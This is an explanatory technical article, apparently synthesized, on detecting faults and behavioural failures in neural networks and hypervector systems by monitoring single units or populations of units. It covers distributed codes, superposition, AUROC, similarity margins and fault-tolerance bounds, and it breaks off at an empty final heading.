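# Detecting failures in distributed neural representations by monitoring single units

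## Units, distributed codes and kinds of failure

A neural network is a computer program made of many small, similar calculating elements, called units. Its behaviour depends on numbers adjusted during training, rather than on rules written by a programmer. To detect when a network has gone wrong, the people running it can check its outputs or look inside it. The simplest way to look inside is to watch one unit and raise an alarm when its value looks odd. How well this works depends on how the network holds its information. Many networks spread each piece of information over a large number of units, so no single unit is essential, and the value of one unit may carry very little information about a failure.

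Researchers call these elements units or neurons, which mean the same thing in an artificial network. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. The result is the unit's activation. A common choice of function, ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves other sums unchanged. With ReLU, inputs of 2 and 3 and weights of 0.5 and 1 give a sum of 4 and an activation of 4. If the second weight were −1, the sum would be −2 and the activation would be 0. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's activations as its inputs. Weights normally stay fixed after training, whereas activations change with every input, so a monitor on a running network mostly tracks activations.

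### Local and distributed codes

The obvious way to store four items in four units is to give each item its own unit. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) calls this a local representation. It contrasts this with a distributed representation, in which each item is a pattern of activity over many units and each unit takes part in many items. Here is a small code of each kind, with 1 for a unit that is on and 0 for a unit that is off.

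| Item | Local code (units 1, 2, 3, 4) | Distributed code (units 1, 2, 3, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 1 0 0 0 | 1 1 0 0 |
| dog | 0 1 0 0 | 0 0 1 1 |
| car | 0 0 1 0 | 1 0 1 0 |
| bus | 0 0 0 1 | 0 1 0 1 |

In the local code, unit 1 being on means "cat", whatever the other units are doing. In the distributed code, unit 1 is on for both "cat" and "car", so you need another unit, such as unit 2, to tell which is meant. Thorpe (1995), quoted in *A theory of the brain* (Roy, 2012), made the general claim that under distributed coding, individual units "cannot be interpreted without knowing the state of other units".

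Roy, who takes the other side of this argument, points out that the unit for a letter in a classic model of reading takes part in many words, so it seems to fit the 1986 definition of a distributed code. Yet on its own it still means that the letter is present. This matters for monitoring because a shared unit can still be readable if the property of interest corresponds to it. For example, Unit 1 in the distributed column perfectly detects words that begin with "ca", even though it can't distinguish cats from cars.

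Why put up with a code that is harder to read? Mostly for efficiency. Hinton and colleagues point out that an on-off unit carries the most information, one bit, when it is on half the time. If the four items are equally common, each unit in the distributed column carries one bit and each unit in the local column about 0.81. Their more surprising result concerns units that each cover a zone of some space and switch on when a point falls inside it. Wide, overlapping zones locate the point more accurately than narrow ones, because any path through the space crosses more zone boundaries. For a feature with six dimensions, doubling the radius of the zones multiplies the accuracy by 32, so long as few features are present at once. Vague units can make a precise code. (The distributed column is also a tiny equal-contribution code, one in which every unit carries about the same amount of information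 about every item.)

A code is redundant when an observer can recover the same information from more than one set of units. Units 1 and 2 of the distributed code identify all four items between them, and so do units 3 and 4, so any single unit can die without making two items look alike. In the local code, if unit 1 dies, "cat" becomes four zeros, the pattern for nothing. But a distributed code need not be redundant. Without units 3 and 4, the code above would still be distributed but no longer redundant. A local code can also be redundant, as Roy notes, since several units can stand for the same thing.

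Trained networks can be highly redundant. *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (2023) reports that in a ResNet50 image classifier trained on images altered to fool it (adversarial training), a random tenth of a layer's neurons was more than 90% similar to the whole layer on a standard measure. A ResNet50 with ordinary training had much less redundancy, and the amount also varied with the task.

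Hinton and colleagues tested the effect of removing one unit from a network. The network linked 20 three-letter strings to 20 arbitrary meanings, each a pattern over 30 output units, through 20 middle units that each served many words. After long training it was right 99.9% of the time. With one middle unit removed, it made 140 errors in 10,000 tests. The damage typically raised the error rate slightly on several words, and no word was lost completely. In 83 of the 140 errors, the output was exactly the meaning of another word, because connections among the output units had pulled the damaged pattern onto a familiar one. Such well-formed wrong answers are a concern for anyone who checks only outputs, although this was a toy network and it seldom failed.

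### Polysemantic units and superposition

Training produces the code in a modern network, and researchers then have to work out what it is. This would be easy if each unit stood for one feature, meaning one property of the input, such as "contains a curve" or "is in French". In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) note that some neurons in image models match a single feature, but that this seems to be rare in large language models.

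A unit that responds strongly to several unrelated things is polysemantic. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes examples that Dreyer and colleagues found in ResNet50. One neuron was highly active for lipstick and wild boars, and another for hedge mazes and toy-sized terriers. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set a stricter test, under which changing the unit's activation must also affect the network's behaviour on each concept.

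*superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites an attempt to explain GPT-2's roughly 307,000 neurons with short descriptions written by GPT-4. The description accounted for more than half of the variation in a neuron's activation in only 5,203 cases, under 2% of the total. Some of the other neurons may have a single meaning that GPT-4 missed, so the result is at best a rough guide to how many neurons are polysemantic.

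The leading explanation for such units is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it in small networks trained on artificial data. When features were sparse (each absent from most inputs), the networks represented extra features, with some interference between them. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) classes superposition as a subtype of distributed representation, which links it to the 1986 idea.

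The smallest example comes from Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Store two features, each either 0 or 1, in a single unit whose activation is

$$h = f_1 - f_2.$$

One unit can encode two features, with an activation of 1 when only the first is present, −1 when only the second is, and 0 when neither is. The scheme fails only when both are present, because they cancel and the activation is 0. If each feature appears independently in 1% of inputs, this happens in one input in 10,000. If the second feature is a warning sign, an alarm on this unit detects it 99% of the time and misses it whenever the first feature is also present.

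Polysemanticity is an observation, and superposition is one explanation of it. Shi and colleagues give an example of polysemanticity without superposition. They start with two features that each have their own unit, then rotate the code by 45 degrees. Both units now respond to both features, but no information is lost, because rotating back restores the original code. This difference matters for monitoring. In the rotated code, a suitable weighted sum of the two units recovers each feature exactly. In the one-unit example, the best linear readout explains only half the variance of either feature, however rare the features are, so a good reading needs a nonlinear step.

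Not every unit mixes many concepts, though. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) compares ordinary language models with mixture-of-experts models, which send each input through a few of many sub-networks. In ordinary models, a probe (a classifier trained to read a concept from activations) often did poorly on a single neuron and improved as neurons were added, whereas in the mixture-of-experts models one neuron was often nearly enough. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 200 neurons, few for a model of that size but far more than one, accounted almost completely for how the language model Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects.

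### What can go wrong

In a unit fault, a unit is dead, stuck or returning a wrong value. Hardware can also corrupt a computation without any particular unit being at fault, as when a chip gets a multiplication wrong, perhaps only once, or a stored weight changes in memory. Engineers call this silent data corruption if no error is reported. The units downstream still compute correctly, but their inputs are wrong. A behavioural failure is a wrong or unwanted output from a network whose units all compute as trained. For example, a language model might invent a court case.

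The distributed code in the table shows why the distinction matters. Suppose the network sees a cat while unit 1 is stuck at 0. The pattern is then 0 1 0 0, which belongs to no item. Counting the active units reveals the fault, because every legitimate pattern has exactly two, but checking unit 1 alone does not, because 0 is its normal value for dogs and buses. If the network sees a dog instead, the stuck unit has the right value and there is nothing to detect yet. Now suppose all four units work properly but the network mistakes the cat for a dog. The pattern is 0 0 1 1, which has the right number of active units and a normal value for each unit, so no check on the form of the code can find the error.

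Running the same input through a healthy copy of the network distinguishes hardware faults from behavioural failures fairly well. A stuck unit or a corrupted multiplication makes the copies disagree, if it changes anything. In a behavioural failure, both copies make the same mistake, apart from any randomness in how the network picks its output, so duplication, the old engineering remedy for faulty parts, does not help. A monitor for behavioural failures needs some internal sign that tends to accompany wrong answers, and only experiments can show whether such a sign exists.

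### Thresholds, false alarms and AUROC

A monitor turns activations into a score and raises an alarm when the score passes a chosen threshold. A single-unit monitor computes the score from one unit, while a population monitor computes it from many, as a weighted sum, a distance or a count like the one above.

A monitor might give four failures scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five normal cases scores of 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.55, it catches three of the four failures and raises a false alarm on one of the five normal cases, a false-alarm rate of 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 removes the false alarm, but the monitor then catches only two failures. Lowering it to 0.25 catches all four failures but increases the false-alarm rate to 60%.

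AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures the monitor's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a random failure gets a higher score than a random normal case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The four failures and five normal cases form 4 × 5 = 20 pairs. The failures at 0.9 and 0.8 each score higher than all five normal cases, the one at 0.6 scores higher than four, and the one at 0.3 scores higher than two. The failure therefore has the higher score in 16 of the 20 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.80.

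A monitor with a good AUROC can still be impractical, because failures are usually rare and most alarms may therefore be false. Suppose a network produces a million outputs a day, of which 100 are failures, and a monitor catches 80 of them at a false-alarm rate of 1%. It also raises about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real.

### Watching a unit and removing it

Much of the evidence about single units comes from ablation, in which an experimenter removes a unit and looks at what changes. Ablation shows what depends on the unit, while monitoring involves no intervention and shows only what someone can learn from the unit's activation. Shi and colleagues place both kinds of finding on a scale of claims about features, with "some decoder can read it" near the bottom and "intervening on it changes behaviour" well above.

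The effect of deleting a unit doesn't establish how useful it is to monitor, or vice versa. Watching unit 1 of the distributed code provides one of the two bits needed to identify the item, yet deleting it loses nothing if the next layer can use the other three units. So finding that deleting a unit does no harm leaves open whether the unit would be useful for detecting failures. Conversely, watching a unit whose activation is 5 on every input is pointless, but the next layer may rely on that constant, and setting the unit to zero could then wreck every output.

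Arora and colleagues distinguish two ways to remove a unit's activation. Zero ablation sets it to 0, while mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset. They note that zero ablation is simpler but can push the network into states that never occur in normal use. Some of the damage may then come from the unusual state and not from the missing information. For the unit that always shows 5, zero ablation may break the network, while mean ablation changes nothing because it replaces 5 with 5.

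## Hypervectors, in which every component counts equally

The four-unit code in the last section could lose one unit without confusing its items. Hyperdimensional computing takes this idea much further, using very long vectors called hypervectors. A hypervector often has 10,000 components, each playing the part of a unit, and the designer fixes the code in advance instead of training it. *Efficient Hyperdimensional Computing with Modular Composite Representations* (Angioli, Kymn and colleagues, 2025) describes every component as contributing equally and independently to the whole. Hypervectors are therefore close to a pure equal-contribution code, which makes them a hard case for single-unit monitoring.

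### Computing with random vectors

To make a vector for a new item, the program sets each of 10,000 components to +1 or −1 at random, with equal probability. To compare two vectors, it counts the components on which they agree, subtracts the number on which they disagree, and divides by the total, which for these vectors gives the cosine similarity. Identical vectors score 1 and opposite vectors score −1. Unrelated vectors agree on about half their components, so they score close to 0, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{D}$ for vectors of $D$ components. With 10,000 components the standard deviation is 0.01, so a chance similarity of 0.05 is very rare. Kanerva (2026), in *Autonomous Learning with High-Dimensional Computing Architecture Similar to von Neumann's*, gives the practically endless supply of nearly unrelated vectors as a major reason for making them so long.

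Bundling, one of two operations that combine vectors, adds them component by component and keeps only the sign of each sum, so each component is set by majority vote. In a bundle of three, a given member differs from the bundle on a component only if both other members disagree with it, which happens a quarter of the time. Each member therefore matches the bundle on 75% of the components, a similarity of 0.5, so the bundle resembles all three. With an even number of vectors, a component's sum can be 0. Kanerva breaks these ties at random, while *Holographic Invariant Storage* (2026) leaves the component at 0.

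Binding multiplies two vectors component by component, and the product resembles neither of them. Multiplying the product by one of the pair gives back the other, because both +1 and −1 square to 1. Stock, Taelman and colleagues (2024), in *Hyperdimensional Computing*, explain that if you only bundle "red", "square", "blue" and "circle", the result doesn't record which colour goes with which shape. Binding solves this. Suppose a program binds "colour" to "red", "shape" to "square" and "size" to "small", then bundles the three products. Multiplying the bundle by "colour" then gives a noisy vector with a similarity of about 0.5 to "red" and about 0 to everything else. The program compares this vector with every item in memory and returns the closest one, a step known as clean-up.

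These operations, plus a reshuffling of components to mark order, are enough for some real tasks. Kanerva describes a program that gave each letter a random vector, built a vector for every three-letter sequence in a text, and added the sequence vectors to make a profile of the language. By comparing profiles, it identified the language of 97.3% of 21,000 test sentences in 21 European languages.

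No component in such a profile stands for a letter or a word ending. Kanerva points out that any subset of the components represents the same thing as the whole vector, only less precisely. This is because similarity is an average over components, and every component is an equally good sample. With only 100 components, the similarities between unrelated vectors scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, ten times that of the full vector.

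### Losing a fifth of the components

Suppose a faulty memory flips the sign of 2,000 of the 10,000 components in the vector for "cat". The other 8,000 still agree with the original, so the similarity is

$$\frac{8{,}000 - 2{,}000}{10{,}000} = 0.6.$$

The vectors for other items still score about 0, give or take 0.01. The damaged vector's similarity to "cat" is therefore 60 standard deviations above chance, and clean-up almost certainly finds the right item. *Hyperdimensional Computing Nanosystem* (Rahimi, Wu and colleagues, 2018) puts the tolerable damage at a third of the components, which still leaves a similarity of 0.33.

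A small subset of components leaves much less margin for error. With 10 components and 1,000 stored items, about one wrong item matches any given pattern perfectly by chance, so those 10 components can't reliably identify anything. With 100 components, the damaged "cat" scores around 0.6 and the best-matching of 1,000 wrong items scores around 0.3, so recognition mostly works.

Thomas, Dasgupta and Rosing (2020), in *A Theoretical Perspective on Hyperdimensional Computing*, prove bounds on how much noise such a code can tolerate. In their scheme, the program declares an item present when its similarity to the stored vector exceeds one half. Interference from other items adds to the noise from faults, so a vector that holds many items tolerates less damage. Their formula also shows how little any single component needs to matter. In a typical code of 1,000 random symbols with 10,000 components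 each, the program decodes a stored symbol correctly with a probability of at least 99% even when a random whole number between −8 and 8 is added to every component, which can turn a +1 into a −6.

Damage compounds when the program combines vectors. If a fault flips 10% of the components in each of two vectors, each keeps a similarity of 0.8 to its original, and their product has a similarity of only 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 to the original product. *A wave-geometric duality for hyperdimensional computing* (2026), which carries out binding with simulated waveforms, reports a similarity of about 0.7, still far above chance, after binding and unbinding vectors with 10% of their components flipped.

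### What one component reveals

Monitoring single units detects some unit faults very well. Suppose component 4,217 is stuck at +1. On any one item this looks normal, because half of all items have +1 there. But a healthy component gives +1 on all of 20 random items with probability $2^{-20}$, or about one in a million, so the stuck one soon stands out. If all 10,000 components are checked for either sign, the chance that some healthy component gives 20 equal values is about 2%. Ten more items reduce that to about 0.002%. The test requires varied items, but no knowledge of what they mean.

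An inverted component, which always returns the wrong sign, passes this test because it still shows +1 half the time. Detecting it requires knowing the correct value. Clean-up can identify the item from the other 9,999 components, and the program can then look up the component's correct value and count disagreements. A healthy component rarely disagrees, an inverted one always does, and one that outputs random signs disagrees half the time.

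Suppose every component works, but the program retrieves "dog" when it should have retrieved "cat". The two vectors agree on about half their components, so a given component has the correct value about half the time. Across items, a component is equally likely to be +1 or −1 whether the answer is right or wrong, so an alarm on that component has an AUROC of 0.5.

As with the four-unit code, watching every component of the retrieved vector doesn't help either, because clean-up returns a perfect stored copy of "dog". Any evidence of the mistake would be in the noisy vector before clean-up, which may have matched "dog" unusually badly, so a monitor has to check that vector.

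### Adding up weak signals

Many failures lie between these cases because they shift many units by a small amount each. Suppose noise normally flips 20% of the components, making them disagree with the retrieved item, and a developing fault raises this to 22%. An alarm on disagreement in a single component has an AUROC of 0.51. The similarity of the whole vector to the item, however, falls from 0.60 to 0.56. If components flip independently, the similarity has a standard deviation of only about 0.008, so the fall is about five standard deviations and easy to detect.

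The general rule follows from elementary statistics. Measure each unit's activation in units of its own noise, so that in normal cases it has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose a failure raises the mean of every unit by $d$, and the monitor adds up $N$ units. The shifts add up to $Nd$. Independent noise partly cancels, so the standard deviation of the sum grows only to $\sqrt{N}$. The separation between failures and normal cases, in standard deviations of the sum, is therefore

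$$\frac{Nd}{\sqrt{N}} = d\sqrt{N}.$$

To turn this into an AUROC, draw one failure and one normal case at random and subtract the normal score from the failure score. Both scores are noisy, so the difference has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, and its mean is the separation. The failure scores higher whenever the difference is positive. If the noise follows a bell curve, which is a good approximation for a sum of many independent units, this gives

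$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\text{separation}}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. For a shift of $d = 0.1$, a tenth of a standard deviation, one unit gives an AUROC of 0.53, which is barely better than guessing. A hundred units give 0.76, and a thousand give 0.99.

This depends heavily on the noise being independent. In real systems, units often fluctuate together, for instance because a bright image raises many activations at once. If every pair of units has a noise correlation of $r$, the variance of the sum is no longer $N$ but $N + N(N-1)r$, and the separation becomes

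$$d\sqrt{\frac{N}{1+(N-1)r}}.$$

As $N$ grows, this levels off at $d/\sqrt{r}$. A correlation of 0.01 is negligible between any two units, but in a sum it keeps this value below $10d$, however many units are added.

| Units added up | AUROC, independent noise | AUROC, correlation 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.76 |

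The ceiling exists because all the units share part of their noise. When the shared noise rises, every unit goes up a little, as it would in a failure. Averaging more units removes the noise specific to each one, but the shared noise remains, and adding units doesn't help distinguish it from a failure. In the right-hand column, going from 1,000 units to 10,000 gains almost nothing.

### How learned networks depart from the formula

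The formula assumes that a failure shifts every unit equally, that all pairs of units have the same noise correlation, and that the monitor takes an unweighted sum. Hypervectors nearly meet these assumptions by design, unless a broken wire disturbs a whole block of components together. Training a network doesn't guarantee that its units will meet them.

When a failure shifts some units more than others, a single unit can detect it better than the sum of all units. Suppose one unit out of 1,000 shifts by two standard deviations in a failure, the rest don't move, and the noise is independent across units. Monitoring that unit alone gives an AUROC of 0.92. Summing all 1,000 adds the noise of the other 999, and the AUROC falls to 0.52. Whether a population monitor is better than a single-unit one therefore depends on how the network spreads the signal.

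*Rotated Robustness* (2026) gives direct evidence that trained networks don't depend equally on all their parts. It describes 500 trials in which bits in the stored weights of OPT-125M, a small language model, were flipped at random at a rate of 3 in 10,000. Most trials left the model close to normal, but 26 wrecked it, and the search for the cause found single bits that could do comparable damage on their own. A hypervector has no such bits. Some training methods make units more equal in importance, though, and real networks fall between the two extremes.

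The assumption about correlation is less restrictive than it looks, because for a plain sum with equal shifts, only the average correlation over all pairs matters. If 1,000 units come in ten independent groups of 100, and the units within a group have identical noise, their sum detects the shift exactly as well as a sum of ten independent units. Adding units helps only if their noise differs from the noise already in the sum.

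Weighting the units differently, rather than simply summing them, can remove the ceiling. Suppose a failure raises half the units by 0.1 and lowers the other half by 0.1, with a noise correlation of 0.01 as before. In a plain sum the shifts cancel, and the AUROC is 0.5 however many units there are. But if the monitor subtracts the second half from the first, the shifts add up and the shared noise cancels, so 1,000 units give an AUROC of 0.99. Finding out which units go up and which go down requires examples of the failure. Measured curves for language models show how much learned weights help in practice.

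### The similarity margin as a monitor

In a hypervector system, the obvious population monitor is the similarity margin, which is the highest similarity minus the second-highest. It needs almost no extra computation, because clean-up already computes the similarity of the noisy vector to every stored item. A large margin means one item matched much better than any other, and a margin near 0 means the program nearly chose a different item.

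Masukawa, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Symbolic Policy Gradient*, use the margin to prove how reliable such a choice is. Their program controls an agent. It stores one hypervector for each possible action, turns the current situation into a vector of length 1, and takes the action whose hypervector is most similar. If each stored sign flips independently with probability $p$, all the similarities shrink on average by a factor of $1-2p$. At 20% flips the factor is 0.6, as in the "cat" example. Shrinking every similarity equally leaves the order unchanged, so the choice can change only if the leftover random noise is larger than the shrunken margin. For $A$ actions and a margin of $\Delta$ before the damage, they show that

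$$\Pr[\text{the choice changes}] \le 2A\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(1-2p)^2\Delta^2}{8}\right).$$

With four actions, 10,000 components and 20% flips, the risk is at most about one in eight million at a margin of 0.2 and 9% at a margin of 0.1. At 0.05 the formula exceeds 1, so it gives no useful limit. The bound is conservative, and a normal approximation gives a risk of roughly 0.4% for each close rival at a margin of 0.05. By either calculation, the risk is concentrated in decisions with small margins, so those are the ones to flag.

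Masukawa and colleagues use the margin only in a proof, but their result suggests two ways to monitor it. A low margin on one input is a reason to distrust that answer, whether the cause is damage or an ambiguous input. A fall in the average margin over many familiar inputs suggests that the memory itself is deteriorating. If 5% of the stored signs flip, the average margin drops by about 10%, possibly before the program makes any extra mistakes. Monitoring a single component could not provide such an early warning, since 95% of the components would be unchanged.

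The margin detects poor matches, so it can miss an error that produces a good match to the wrong vector. For example, an attacker could choose which components of a noise-free "cat" vector to flip. The vectors for "cat" and "dog" differ on about 5,000 components. If the attacker flips 2,500 of these, the vector becomes equally similar to both, and the margin falls to 0. If the attacker flips all 5,000, the vector becomes identical to the one for "dog", with a full margin. The same thing happens without an attacker if an earlier stage of the system mistakes a cat for a dog and passes on a clean "dog" vector.

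### Fault injection on hypervector hardware

In *XL-HD*, Moon, Masum and colleagues (2026) designed a hypervector classifier for chips that compute inside resistive memory. The classifier learns its class vectors by gradient descent and then reduces them to one bit per component, so each component still has the same weight. In simulation, the team flipped bits at rates of up to 15% and measured the loss in quality.

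| Share of bits flipped | Deep neural network | XL-HD, 1,000 components | XL-HD, 10,000 components |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.9% | 0.08% | 0.0% |
| 5% | 16.3% | 0.49% | 0.18% |
| 10% | 26.4% | 2.33% | 1.07% |
| 15% | 40.0% | 5.16% | 3.34% |

The longer vectors lose less, as the theory predicts. But they do lose something, probably on inputs whose margins were small to begin with.

The gap between the neural network and the hypervectors may have more than one cause. *Learning from Hypervectors* (Aygun, Moghadam and colleagues, 2023) notes that hypervectors have no especially error-prone bits, whereas flipping the leading bit or the sign bit of an ordinary binary number changes its value drastically. A network that stores its weights as ordinary numbers is therefore fragile partly because of the number format, however evenly it spreads its information.

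Masukawa and colleagues ran a fairer comparison on a simulated building-control task. They tested their hypervector controller against a neural network and a simple linear controller. They stored the parameters of all three in the same formats, with 1, 2, 4 or 8 bits per number, and flipped bits at random. The hypervector controller generally deteriorated more gradually than the other two. This supports the view that the distributed code itself helps the controller tolerate errors, although their proof covers only the one-bit case.

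Rahimi and colleagues built a hardware system from carbon nanotube transistors and resistive memory. It told pairs of languages apart with 98% accuracy even when 78% of its hypervector outputs were stuck at 0 or 1. A stuck output is right half the time by chance, so 78% stuck outputs do about as much harm as flipping 39% of the components. Both leave an expected similarity of 0.22 to the original. At this level of damage, most single-unit alarms would correctly go off while the system as a whole kept giving right answers.

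Faults can also affect the circuit that measures similarity. Thomann, Genssler and Amrouch (2022), in *HW/SW Co-design for Reliable TCAM-based In-memory Brain-inspired Hyperdimensional Computing*, simulated a memory that counts mismatches directly, using a transistor model they had calibrated against Intel's measurements. Lowering the voltage cut energy use by up to a factor of six but made the counts unreliable, with error probabilities of up to 39%. Classification accuracy fell only slightly, though language recognition and handwritten digit recognition tolerated different amounts of error. A margin monitor on such a chip would rely on the same faulty counts, so its threshold would have to allow for errors in the measurement as well as in the vectors.

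## Networks that keep working after neurons die

Hypervectors survive the loss of components because their designer spreads every item evenly over all the components. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee an even spread, so a trained network may depend heavily on a few units. Several methods make trained networks more tolerant of dead units, but they also make dead units harder to detect from the network's output.

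In *Fault Tolerance in Distributed Neural Computing*, Kulakov, Zwoliński and Reeve (2015) distinguish fault tolerance from graceful degradation. A fault-tolerant network still meets its specification after a fault, while a network that degrades gracefully gets worse gradually as faults accumulate instead of failing all at once.

### Training with unreliable units

Training a network with faults can make it tolerate them. In *Nets with Unreliable Hidden Nodes Learn Error-Correcting Codes*, Judd and Munro (1992) trained small networks whose middle units randomly misfired. In one experiment, 8 inputs fed 30 middle units, which fed 8 outputs. One input was on at a time, and the network had to turn on the matching output. Each middle unit gave a value between −1 and 1, and a misfire reversed its sign. Judd and Munro trained four such networks, with misfire probabilities of 0, 5%, 10% and 30% per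 unit, and then tested them at many misfire rates. The networks trained with more misfires coped better with them.

To find out why, they measured the distances between the middle-layer patterns for different inputs. In networks with 16 inputs, the average and smallest distances both grew with the misfire rate in training, until that rate approached 50%. Ordinary training left the patterns closer together than necessary.

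Patterns that differ on more units can tolerate more failures, as in error-correcting codes. Suppose every unit gives +1 or −1 and two patterns differ on seven units. If three of those units reverse, the damaged pattern is still closer to the original than to the other pattern, but a fourth reversal makes it closer to the other. A dead unit that gives 0 does half as much damage as a reversed one, so the original remains the better match even if six of the seven units die.

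A network can also learn a code that suits a particular pattern of faults. In another experiment, the middle layer had six units in two groups of three, and at most one unit in each group misfired at a time. The network learned to store three copies of one bit in each group, so that two good units could outvote a bad one. A single layer of weights can't decode this code, and the network succeeded only when Judd and Munro added two reliable units to do part of the decoding. The code would also help a monitor detect a reversed unit, whose value looks normal on its own but differs from those of its two partners.

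Edwards and Murray (1998) penalised uneven importance during training so that the network would spread its computation widely. As a simplified example, a penalty on squared weights favours two weights of 0.5 over weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Both pairs add up to 1, but the squares add up to 0.5 for the even pair and 0.82 for the uneven one.

### How many units can fail

El Mhamdi and Guerraoui (2017), in *When Neurons Fail*, calculated how many neurons a network can lose while its accuracy is still guaranteed. They distinguish crashed neurons, which stop sending values and are counted as 0, from Byzantine neurons, which may send any value. "Byzantine" comes from distributed computing, where it describes a component that can fail in arbitrary ways.

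Their simplest result concerns crashes in a network with one layer of units, each with an activation between 0 and 1, and an output that is a weighted sum of the activations. The network tolerates any $N_\text{fail}$ crashes as long as

$$N_\text{fail} \le \frac{\varepsilon - \varepsilon'}{w_m}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest output error the user will accept, $\varepsilon'$ is the largest error the healthy network already makes, and $w_m$ is the largest weight from any unit to the output. A crash changes a unit's activation by at most 1, so it changes the output by at most $w_m$. The changes from $N_\text{fail}$ crashes add up to at most $N_\text{fail}\,w_m$, which must not exceed $\varepsilon - \varepsilon'$. No better guarantee is possible from these quantities alone, because the crashes might hit the units with the largest weights on an input where all their activations are close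 to 1.

Two example networks each have 100 units whose weights add up to 1. In the even network, every unit has a weight of 1/100. In the uneven network, one unit has a weight of 1/2 and the other 99 have weights of 1/198 each. In both networks, every unit's activation is 1 and the slack is 0.05.

| | Even network | Uneven network |
|---|---|---|
| Output with all units working | 1 | 1 |
| Output after losing one unit | 0.99 | 0.5 (heavy unit) or 0.995 (light unit) |
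| Average drop from losing a random unit | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Crashes the bound allows | 5 | 0 |

The average drop is the same in both networks, so an experimenter who deleted random units and reported only the average would find no difference between them. The uneven network can lose nine light units and stay within the slack, but the bound has to allow for the worst case.

Byzantine neurons are harder to tolerate. If one unit in the even network sends 50 when it should send 1, the output rises by 0.49, almost as large a change as losing the heavy unit in the uneven network. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui show that no network can tolerate even one Byzantine neuron if the values it sends are unlimited. They therefore assume a limit, $C$, on what a faulty neuron can transmit. For a network with $L$ layers, they then bound the output error by

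$$C\,w_\text{out}\sum_{l=1}^{L} f_l\; g_{l+1}\,g_{l+2}\cdots g_L, \qquad\text{with}\quad g_j = K\,w_j\,(N_j-f_j).$$

Here layer $j$ has $N_j$ units, of which $f_j$ are faulty. The largest weight into that layer is $w_j$, the largest weight into the output is $w_\text{out}$, and $K$ is the steepest slope of the function that each unit applies to its sum. Layer $j$ can multiply an error from the previous layer by at most $g_j$. Faults in the last layer have no such factors because only the output follows that layer. The network tolerates the faults if this quantity is below the slack.

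The factors multiply because an error in one unit reaches every healthy unit in the next layer, and these all pass it on. With 100 units, a largest weight of 1/100 and a slope of 1/4, the factor is 1/4, so errors shrink from layer to layer. With 1,000 units and a largest weight of 0.1, the factor is 25, and the guarantee is useless after a few layers. The actual error may be much smaller, since the formula uses the largest weight for every connection and assumes that no errors cancel. If the weights are kept small enough for a useful guarantee, the network needs more units to produce the same output.

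### Why tolerance hides a fault from the output

Suppose the output of each 100-unit network normally fluctuates with a standard deviation of 0.05. Losing the heavy unit in the uneven network shifts the output by ten standard deviations, which is easy to detect. Losing a unit in the even network shifts it by only a fifth of a standard deviation, so an alarm on the output has an AUROC of 0.56.

Both losses look the same at the unit itself, a drop from 1 to 0. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui assume a sigmoid activation function, which never outputs exactly 0 in a healthy neuron, so a single exact 0 is enough to identify a crash. With ReLU, healthy units often output 0, so a monitor has to check that the unit stays at 0 across many varied inputs, as with the stuck hypervector component.

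In an even network, monitoring a unit easily reveals that it has died, but its death barely changes the output. The even network can lose five units and stay within tolerance, but a sixth loss may take it over the limit, and someone watching only the output gets little warning. Kulakov and colleagues caution that a network may work adequately up to some number of faults and then get abruptly worse. Counting dead units shows how many more the network can lose, so single-unit monitoring is valuable for maintenance even while every answer is still right.

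### Fault injection in ordinary networks

Spare units do not make every network fault-tolerant. In *Analysis of Fault Tolerance in Artificial Neural Networks* (*Journal of Parallel and Distributed Computing*), Piuri (2001) injected faults into networks that sorted patterns into six classes. He tested many three-layer networks, from the smallest that could do the task to about double that size, and some five-layer ones. Some faults altered single weights or inputs, while others made a neuron's output wrong.

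Faults in single weights had very little effect, and even several at once did little harm. But a single faulty neuron easily caused substantial classification errors, even in networks with more neurons than they needed. Adding neurons did not reliably reduce these errors. When the fault was in the first layer, the error was high in the smallest networks, as expected, but rose again in some of the largest.

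Piuri then retrained the damaged networks, which almost eliminated the effect of weight faults but only reduced the effect of neuron faults. His equations show why a complete repair may be impossible. Suppose a layer of $H$ neurons loses one, and retraining adjusts the weights from the other $H-1$. To compensate fully for the loss, each neuron in the next layer must receive the same sum as before on every input pattern. With $P$ patterns, that makes $P$ equations in $H-1$ unknowns for each receiving neuron. If there are six patterns, a layer of ten neurons leaves nine unknowns for six equations, which normally have a solution. A layer of five leaves only four unknowns, so there is usually no exact solution. Later layers may still correct part of the remaining error.

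Faults in the output layer were the most damaging. These networks used a local code there, with one output neuron per class, so a network that loses an output neuron can no longer output that class, however well the earlier layers distribute their information. Retraining the other neurons can't replace the lost one.

These results don't really contradict the theory of fault tolerance. Piuri used standard training, which Judd and Munro had found doesn't spread codes out well, and a single large weight is enough to remove El Mhamdi and Guerraoui's guarantee. His experiments are good evidence that spare neurons alone don't make a network tolerant, but weaker evidence about networks trained to spread their computation, or about modern networks with thousands of units in a layer.

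### Error checks in each neuron

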